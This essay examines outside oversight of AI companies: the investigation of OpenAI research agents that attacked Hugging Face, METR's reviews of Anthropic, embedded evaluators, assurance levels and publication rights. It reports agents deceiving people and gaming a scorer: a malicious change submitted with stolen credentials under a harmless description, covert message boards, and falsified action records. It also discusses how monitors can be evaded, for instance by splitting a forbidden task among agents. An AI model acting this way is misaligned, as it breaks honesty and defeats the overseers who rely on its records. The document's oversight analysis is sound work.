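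GPT-5.6 Sol missed a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. Sol's summary didn't make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. When the investigators had another copy of Sol review the case, it suggested that the first copy might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents had approved the change.

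The investigators noticed no deliberate lies by Sol but weren't confident they would have caught them. They checked its work by hand where they could. To see how complete their records were, they took 100 random messages and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. They estimated that their set included the agents behind well over 95% of the messages. This makes the counts of agents and messages fairly convincing. The descriptions of the agents' motives rely more on Sol's reading, which may have been too charitable. A model from another company might have had different biases, but to use one, OpenAI would have had to show its confidential transcripts to a competitor's system.

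#### What the report added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI published its own report the same day, 26 August. It covers a longer period and admits a serious failure. According to Forlini, OpenAI didn't know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week later. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims.

In their own report, the investigators wrote that about 1,200 of the agents found ways to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined the attack. They found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that their cheating would look legitimate. OpenAI hadn't switched on the check the agents were trying to fool. The Decoder had reported that the goal was to steal the test's solutions, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce valid answers by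 cheating. This matters for preventing another attack, because better protection of the answers would not have removed the agents' main motive.

The investigators also found that agents had falsified part of the record of their actions in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All these cases were small, obvious tests, and the reasoning the investigators saw was about deceiving the scorer, not people. But agents can alter such records, which matters to anyone who relies on them to supervise AI.

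OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed them to quote 30 passages of raw reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report, and cut some context about how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators say they marked every cut that mattered to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected some judgement calls during editing, but they stand by their findings.

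### Anthropic's claim that its risk is low

Outsiders can check whether the evidence in a company's risk report supports its conclusions. METR did this for Anthropic in October 2025 with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report, from February, on the risks of AI that does AI research, and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and wording, and because people have difficulty answering such questions accurately.

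A section of the August report argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Anthropic engaged METR to review this section as well, resulting in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers saw only the internal version of the report. They couldn't test the models or inspect the records behind Anthropic's statements.

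The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The favourable verdict is temporary, because a more capable model would remove the main reason for it.

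The internal version contained some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not alter their conclusions.

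### How fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

METR had much better access for its November assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied test scores for unreleased models, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models.

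Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied partly on an index that combines many tests. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models gave 1.4 times.

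METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, but was quite unsure. In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight, since a researcher who can set up experiments 12 times faster may still choose the wrong ones or have to wait for computing power.

The review also revealed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In its public August report, the company said that AI was not yet speeding up its research "by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*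 (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

#### The missing evidence

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made cuts and identify the findings that depended on the removed evidence. METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

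Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. This is a serious concern, especially for anyone who thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. But much of the evidence was open to interpretation, so a second opinion from someone who could see it would be particularly useful.

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), declined on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the material but did not justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

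### Whether a company can host an independent review

SE Gyges doubts METR's independence and its authority over Anthropic, and thinks METR has too few staff to act as a check on the company. Gyges was responding to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place in banks, although a bank can't send its supervisors away.

The terms of the four reviews support much of this criticism. The reviewers can fairly be said to have reached their conclusions independently, but in each review the companies decided what they could see and could remove non-public information.

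Yet without these reviews, the public would know less about the falsified transcripts, the weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and its private estimate of how much AI was speeding up its work. Greenblatt (2026) calls the OpenAI investigation an excellent precedent. That may be generous, given how much the agreement excluded, but OpenAI provided more data when the investigators asked.

When a company can cut text from an outside review, readers have reason to believe any criticism that remains, because the company had both a motive and an opportunity to remove it. Favourable findings deserve more caution, since the evidence against them might be missing. The statement that Anthropic's report was "far from adequate" is therefore easier to trust than the statement that the risk was low, even though both come from the same reviewers.

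How much a company removed from a review is a poor way to compare reviews, because a company that shows reviewers very little has little to remove. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review and most of the key evidence from the November one, but the November reviewers had seen far more than the October reviewers.

### What an air-accident investigator can do

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent government agency, investigates without needing the airline's invitation. It has much greater powers than the investigators at OpenAI.

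| Power | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an investigation | The law requires it to investigate civil air accidents | Needed OpenAI's invitation |
| Choosing the questions | Sets its own scope | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Getting evidence | Can enter the site, examine wreckage and records, and issue subpoenas | Could request data and interviews |
| Publishing | Decides for itself, within legal limits on material such as cockpit recordings | OpenAI could remove non-public information |
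| Getting a response | The Department of Transportation must answer recommendations addressed to it | No right to an answer, and repairs were out of scope |

The NTSB also depends on help from the companies it investigates. Engineers from the aircraft's manufacturer usually join the investigation because they know the aircraft best, but they have no vote on the board's conclusions. So it wasn't a flaw that OpenAI's researchers helped METR understand the data. But an aircraft manufacturer can't exclude its plane's design from the investigation or delete a paragraph about it.

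Compulsory investigations would also address one of METR's worries, that investigators might soften a report so that other companies will invite them. The NTSB doesn't need an airline's invitation to investigate. American law keeps the board's reports out of lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight its conclusions. The board can't order an airline to change anything, so its influence comes largely from its access to evidence and freedom to publish.

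Speed is one advantage of the voluntary approach. The OpenAI investigators published about six weeks after the attack ended, while a full NTSB investigation often takes a year or more. But the NTSB usually issues a short preliminary report within about a month and then continues investigating. The OpenAI investigation could similarly have been a first stage, followed by a second on safeguards and training.

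An AI investigator would face some problems that are rare in aviation. Everyone notices when an airliner crashes, but Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. Even an investigator with the power to enter a company's offices needs someone to report the incident, and reporting is a matter for the law. Evidence can also change before anyone collects it. When OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, agents had already gained enough control of its systems to alter the messages. The investigators thought they had probably not done so but could not rule it out.

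In another respect, AI incidents should be easier to investigate than aircraft accidents, because an AI model survives intact as a file. Investigators could run it many times in a sealed environment, changing its instructions or task each time, whereas nobody can fly a wrecked aircraft again to see what would have happened in better weather. The encrypted copy of OpenAI's research model might have made such tests possible, but the investigators had no right to use it.

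## Evaluators embedded in AI companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff, preferably before anything has gone wrong. They stay longer than the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, who spent six days at OpenAI and had to ask for whatever they wanted to see. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced that they would host embedded evaluators.

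Arrangements that companies call "embedded" can differ in at least six ways:

- whether the evaluators work on the company's premises or connect from elsewhere
- how long they stay
- how their access compares with an employee's
- whether they choose their own questions
- whether they can talk freely to staff
- what they can do when they disagree with the company

Suppose engineers switched off a safety monitor for a week because it was slowing down their experiments. The company's documents describe the monitor but don't mention that it was off. An evaluator with access to the logs could find the gap, but only by looking at the right week. An engineer might mention it over lunch, but if the evaluator may speak only to people on an approved list, the engineer who knows about the gap may not be on it.

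### Whether testing the finished model comes too late

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model in its final form, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough:

1. A model can do serious damage while only the company's own staff are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.
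2. Many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Monitors may not cover every use, for instance.
3. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

Apollo concludes that evaluators need to be embedded and have the same access as employees.

Copies of an unreleased research model carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, which is good evidence for the first premise. A METR researcher inside Anthropic got past the company's monitors, which supports the second. The third is a weaker reason to embed evaluators. Evaluators inside a company can read records of a model's real work, but the model may recognise their artificial tests as easily as anyone else's.

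The three premises, if true, show only that outsiders need earlier versions of a model and records of its use, which a company could provide through a secure connection. The case for working on site is that evaluators often don't know what to ask for until an employee tells them. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".

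Embedded evaluators might not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaching Hugging Face. OpenAI's own staff had more access than any outsider, and they took about a week to learn about it. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and someone whose only job was to look for such behaviour would have had about two months to notice it.

Apollo's argument is about losing control of AI, and faults like the refund chatbot's don't require this kind of access.

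### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, after details of the attack became public, leaders of AI companies called for slower development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the companies committed to giving outsiders employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was among the first, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also spoke in favour of embedding.

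Apollo welcomed the pledges but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked enough access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

"Employee-like" is also vague, since a new recruit in the sales department is an employee too. The AI Evaluator Forum was more precise in its open letter of 18 September. It asked for the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with relevant staff. The only exception was for sensitive data about customers and other third parties. The letter's other four conditions are:

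- Evaluators are independent of the companies and control what they write.
- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- Evaluators can describe their methods, access and terms, speak directly to the company's board, and publish their evidence. The company may remove material only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests such as security and privacy.
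- Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and can count on funding even after an unflattering report.

A company would struggle to meet the last condition by itself, because an evaluator can't be sure the company will keep paying after an embarrassing finding. A fund outside the company's control would be more convincing.

OpenAI published its own principles four days after the letter. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains the two terms the principles depend on. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test, such as "our monitors would detect an agent that tried to copy itself". A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and states the assumptions and the remaining risk.

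OpenAI wants different assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases. Some would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff keep to the stated conditions, and whether training rewards deception, while others would try to break its safeguards. Companies would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

Checking a company's claims keeps an assessment manageable and gives it a clear result. But the company writes the claims, so they may omit a danger that nobody there has thought of. OpenAI says it also wants assessors to identify risks it may have missed. They need extra time and access to do this.

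### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gave them laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, and encouraged staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

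Anthropic also gave up the right to veto METR's publications. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and the design of its models. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

These terms are much better than those of the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which Anthropic could have vetoed. But Anthropic's broader right to redact any non-public information still applied to METR's November assessment of AI-driven research, perhaps because that work had started in August. Later reports will show whether the narrower categories make much difference.

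Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Hugging Face has first-hand experience of an attack by another company's agents, though it also hosts models that compete with Anthropic's.

### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI chose four organisations for its pilots, which it announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

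Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the training or controls that are supposed to keep it or its successors safe. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
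2. Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
3. No model attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

The pilot covers all four claims. The third depends heavily on the fourth, because having no recorded attempts is weak evidence if nobody could have noticed one.

Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks from early December to see how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It will get access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning, including at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It can also read selected tests, safety case documents and many transcripts. It can ask for more, and will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

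METR's assignment is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. According to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, focused on the monitors.

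Goodfire, in which Anthropic has invested, will study the inside of models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in making improvements, but it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to an audit. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

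The three arrangements with the most detailed terms compare as follows:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models subvert training or controls | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Team and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety cases |
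| Payment | METR takes none, but uses free tokens | Apollo normally charges a market rate | None, but OpenAI covers computing and workspace |
| Conflicts of interest | No shares in Anthropic or financial dependence on it | Disclosure and cooling-off periods | Disclosure and cooling-off periods, with staff screened by OpenAI |
| Disagreements | METR can criticise redactions publicly | Apollo can explain publicly how limits affect its conclusions | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |
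| Publication | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information | One report, with redactions and no results on internal-only models |

A cooling-off period is a wait between working for a company and evaluating it, in either order. Requiring one would address Bak-Coleman's complaint about evaluators who have just left a company or are about to join it.

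The pilots also differ in size. METR's assessment of AI-driven research at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, based on the staff numbers that Bot Mutiny reports. Apollo's pilot will take about 100 person-weeks if all six of its people work full time.

### The promise and the terms

Altman promised "employee-like access", but OpenAI's announcement offers "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's team can talk to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system.

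Internal messages can contain information that official results leave out. For example, OpenAI employees reportedly discussed ChatGPT's flattery in a Slack channel before the April 2025 update. An evaluator who could read the test results but not Slack might have agreed that the update was ready.

Mowshowitz is glad that the pilots exist, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but concludes that they don't fulfil Altman's pledge. OpenAI instead presents them as meeting commitments that are much easier to satisfy, those in the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

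OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce calls its pilot a first step and plans a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027.

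Starting small is reasonable, because both sides have to learn how to protect secrets and share evidence. That doesn't explain why Transluce may publish results only about released models. Apollo argues that models used only inside the company are one of the main reasons to embed evaluators, but the public won't see what Transluce finds in them. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside OpenAI's management will at least read it. But the terms Transluce has announced don't oblige OpenAI to act on the findings.

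Even so, the terms are better than they were a year earlier. In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts required written approval before any publication and treated their terms as confidential, so a tester might not have been able to tell readers what it had agreed to. Apollo now has what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

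#### Publishing what employees say

Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer told Apollo about the week without a monitor, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and report that. Without the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI for confirmation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report that and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions.

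This rule has some merit because an employee can be wrong or know only part of the story, and a formal statement puts the company on record. But it gives OpenAI some control over criticism that exists only in people's memories. After a refusal, readers would know that something was missing, but not necessarily what it was.

### Three dismissals

By 9 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees amid accusations, which they denied, that they had shared confidential information with METR. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so talking to evaluators had been part of the job. NPR reports that the three later said they worried OpenAI was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. When the pilots were announced, Korbak called Altman's pledge "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk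 back quietly.

The public accounts don't settle whether the accusation was true. A company has to be able to act against employees who give away secrets, and people it has dismissed may judge it harshly. But either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly to evaluators. Someone who isn't sure whether a detail is confidential can avoid any risk by not mentioning it, and the evaluators wouldn't know it had been left out.

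An approved list could partly help, because the people on it know they are allowed to talk. But it wouldn't help an employee who isn't on it and wants to report a problem without the company finding out, because Apollo would have to involve OpenAI first. The Forum's conditions protect evaluators from retaliation, but not the employees who speak to them.

### What closeness adds and what it may cost

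By early December, the pilots at OpenAI had barely begun, and the main published findings from embedded work came from METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. One finding depended on access to Anthropic's private risk report, which let METR check the company's public statement that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. METR could not have made this check by testing a finished model. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

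The loss of independence is harder to observe. An embedded evaluator depends on the company for a desk, a laptop and future invitations, and spends weeks among people who are probably likeable and sincere about safety. The evaluator then finds it easier to accept their explanations and more awkward to publish something that will hurt them.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who have had this problem. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, review its supervision of banks. Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred too much to the banks, and one employee claimed to have seen this happen within three weeks of starting the job. These examiners had legal powers and were not paid by the banks. Evaluators at AI companies have no such powers, so they may find it harder to resist the same pressure.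 American law also bars a bank's senior examiner from working for that bank for a year after leaving the regulator.

Shorter stays would leave less time for friendships to form, but also less time to learn how the company works. Alternatively, one team could collect evidence inside the company while colleagues who have never met the company's staff decide what the evidence shows. Those colleagues would need to see confidential material, so the company would have to trust more people with it. The company might also want a say in choosing them, as OpenAI already has with Transluce's embedded staff.

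## Assurance levels and the right to publish

Few people will see what an embedded evaluator sees, so the public can judge an evaluation's conclusion only if the evaluator explains what it covers. Apollo Research wants embedded evaluators to confirm or refute specific safety claims by the developer and report the results publicly.

Suppose a developer claims that "our monitoring covers all internal AI agents" and an auditor checks this. A useful conclusion would state:

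- **the claim:** the company monitors every agent that runs on its computers, including agents in research and training
- **the criteria:** an agent counts as covered if a monitor checks its full record within an hour
- **the evidence:** the company's list of 50,000 agent sessions in February, the monitor's log and 12 interviews
- **the confidence:** how likely the auditor thinks it is that the conclusion is right, and why
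- **the end date:** 30 June, or earlier if the company adds a new way to start agents

Without the criteria, the claim could be true but worthless, since a monitor that reads one message in a thousand could also be said to "cover" every agent. Sampling also cannot prove a claim about "all" sessions. If the auditor checks 300 sessions at random and finds a monitor on each, the auditor can be 95% confident only that no more than about 1% of the 50,000 sessions, or 500, are unmonitored. Comparing the full list with the full log would show whether every session was monitored, provided the list is complete.

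Auditors in other fields offer two standard levels of assurance. With "limited assurance", they state that they noticed nothing to contradict the claim. With "reasonable assurance", they do much more work and state that the claim is right in all important respects.

Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the model version, safety settings and use it covers, and the changes that would require a new assessment. There is not yet any agreement on how large such a change must be. Readers also can't see most changes inside a company, so it also helps to give each certificate a fixed end date.

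### Four kinds of opinion

Financial auditors choose between four kinds of opinion, which would also suit the monitoring claim.

| Opinion | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The claim is right in all important respects | Every session on the list appears in the monitor's log |
| Qualified | The claim is right apart from a stated exception | One team ran 400 sessions without a monitor |
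| Adverse | The claim is wrong as a whole | A third of sessions, across most teams, had no monitor |
| None, known as a disclaimer | The auditor lacks the evidence to judge | The company won't provide the list of sessions |

Even a small exception in a qualified opinion can be serious. The 400 unmonitored sessions are only 0.8% of the total, but if they were the only ones that used the company's most capable model, the exception matters more than the rest of the report.

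Whether a disclaimer should count against a company depends on why the evidence is missing. The evaluator who declined to judge a model's alignment because it kept talking about being tested had no reason to blame the developer. But a company that withholds its list of sessions is responsible for the gap in evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an "adverse inference" when a company refuses access without a good reason, which means treating the refusal as evidence against it. Financial auditors are more cautious. When evidence is missing, they give a qualified opinion or none, and they give an adverse opinion only if they have evidence that the accounts are wrong. A company with a serious problem to hide would much prefer a disclaimer to an adverse opinion, so the adverse inference rule would give it less reason to withhold the list.

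### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an opinion deserves. The AALs take into account both what an evaluator receives and how well the audit would stand up to a dishonest company, whereas the Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues describe only what the evaluator receives.

| Level | Access | Time | What could still escape the auditor | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
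|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several model versions through an API, chain of thought, filters on or off, some documents | Weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Also a partial view of the internals, samples of logs and training data, safety cases, interviews across departments | At least months | Sophisticated fraud, hidden systems, problems outside the samples | Early to mid-2026 |
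| AAL-3, high | Also white-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Sabotaged monitoring tools, collusion between several parties | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Also tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Continuous | Completely new ways of cheating | Perhaps late 2027 |

An auditor assessing the monitoring claim at AAL-1 would rely heavily on the company's written statements. A clean opinion would mean that the auditor found nothing obvious to contradict those statements for the one system examined. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that work at this level wouldn't count as an audit under some other industries' standards.

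At AAL-2, the auditor would sample the logs and ask engineers whether anyone switches the monitor off. This should expose carelessness, but a company with a secret second computing cluster could still pass. An AAL-3 auditor would follow the monitoring for years and could look into anything, so most attempts at concealment would fail.

AAL-4 auditors would plan for a company determined to cheat. For instance, they would test samples of its hardware for tampering and offer employees rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

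They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The 2027 dates assumed large investments that would have to begin soon. They roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year.

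### Whether one grade can mislead

The grade describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is favorable. An AAL-3 audit could leave little doubt that a company's safeguards are very poor. If the company then advertised that it had "completed an AAL-3 audit", a customer reading quickly might think its safeguards had been rated highly.

An accurate finding about one part of a company can also mislead readers about the rest. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens, and each could affect the monitoring claim:

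- The auditor examines the agents that write product code but not an unreleased research model with wider permissions.
- After the audit, the company gives its agents a new tool that the monitor doesn't record.
- Each agent looks harmless to its monitor, but several agents divide a forbidden task between them.
- The monitoring works, but a thief copies the model from a badly protected server and runs it elsewhere.

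The attack on Hugging Face combined an unreleased research model with cooperation between agents, so these are practical concerns. AAL-1 auditors knowingly accept several such errors. Audits at higher levels reduce them by covering more of the company.

Some reviews don't fit any one level. For its November assessment of Anthropic, METR interviewed employees and studied the company's computing power, which is similar to the access an AAL-2 auditor would get. But METR never tried the unreleased models, and even an AAL-1 auditor would get to question the model under review. Calling the assessment AAL-2 would overstate what METR knew about the models, but calling it AAL-1 would understate what METR knew about the company.

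The best kind of evidence also depends on the claim. In the fairness experiment by Goyal and colleagues, more queries helped more than deeper access did. For such a question, an AAL-1 auditor with many queries could be more reliable than an AAL-3 auditor with few. An AAL-3 auditor would rarely have so little data, but the grade alone doesn't rule it out.

Grading each claim separately would avoid most of these problems. A report could assign AAL-2 to its claim about monitoring coverage and AAL-1 to its claim about hidden abilities. Insurers and government buyers may still want a single grade to write into a contract. In that case, the lowest grade among the claims they rely on would be safer than an average.

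### Who decides what the public can read

The right to publish needs its own rules, because a thorough audit can remain secret even though a journalist with an ordinary account can publish everything. For example, an auditor might find that a company's monitor doesn't check agents during training because doing so would slow down a new training method. The company might then want to cut this passage from the report because it considers the method a trade secret.

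A company with a veto can block the whole report, and readers may never learn that the report existed. Even if the company never uses its veto, an auditor who expects to be blocked may soften the report in advance.

A contract can instead limit redactions to stated grounds, such as customer data and training methods. The company could then remove the description of the method, but not the fact that some agents run unmonitored. This works well if the report can describe the risk without revealing the secret. If the words "during training" would help a competitor guess the method, the two sides will disagree about whether the company may cut them.

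An outside referee could settle this by reading the passage in confidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest arbitration, or a decision by a standard-setting body once one exists. The referee would need technical knowledge and independence from both sides, and such people are hard to find in a field this small.

The auditor can also state what is missing, for example that the company removed evidence about one group of agents and that the conclusion depends on that evidence. This usually takes little effort and warns readers to be careful, but it doesn't give them the evidence. It can also be difficult, because describing a redaction may reveal what it conceals, as METR found with some of Anthropic's redactions.

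In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed an economic argument that companies face pressure to publish their results when readers can tell that they are withholding them. Companies with the best results publish them. Readers then assume that the silent companies did worse, so the best of those publish too, and so on until only the worst stay silent. The argument fails if readers don't know that an audit took place, so a public list of audits that have begun would be useful. The argument is also weaker when some companies have honest reasons for secrecy, as AI companies sometimes do.

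Finally, a regulator could receive the full report in confidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend this in some cases, and think the company's board and relevant executives should also get the full text. The company would publish a summary, and the auditor would confirm that it is fair. This keeps the training method confidential while informing a regulator that may be able to order a repair. But the public has to trust the regulator, which needs staff who can understand the report.

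A contract can combine limited redactions, a referee, a statement of what is missing and a report to a regulator. Giving the company a veto as well would undo much of the public benefit, because the company could block publication whatever the referee decided.

### The dispute of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But in the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

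The companies worried that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to competitors. The negotiators discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams, and preventing evaluators from working at two companies at once. It is reasonable to stop one person from working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but a ban on whole organisations would have forced METR to choose between them. Observers could do more damage, because an engineer is less likely to tell an evaluator that a monitor was off for a week if a colleague is listening.

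Anthropic said in its 15 October announcement that it keeps some safety information secret because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see this information and publish evidence and conclusions on the public's behalf. The evaluators had already demanded full editorial control in the AI Evaluator Forum's September letter.

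Both sides have a point, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, as another of Reuters' sources noted. For example, the amount of computing power used in a training run could help a competitor plan its own run and help an evaluator predict how capable the next model will be. But the companies also had a financial reason to want favourable reports, since Reuters mentions possible stock market listings at trillion-dollar valuations.

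*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, but that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, and that it usually removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose large cuts.

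Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced two days after the Reuters story, contained no veto, which is consistent with its statement about evaluators it already knew. Its rule for newcomers is harder to defend. A new evaluator may well misunderstand a result, but the company could point out the mistake without the power to block the report. The rule would also mainly affect the organisations with different viewpoints that the Forum wants companies to admit.

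A company can influence a report just by commenting on it. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face investigators revised their report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. A list of redactions wouldn't reveal such changes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document the company's responses and, where appropriate, include them in the final record.

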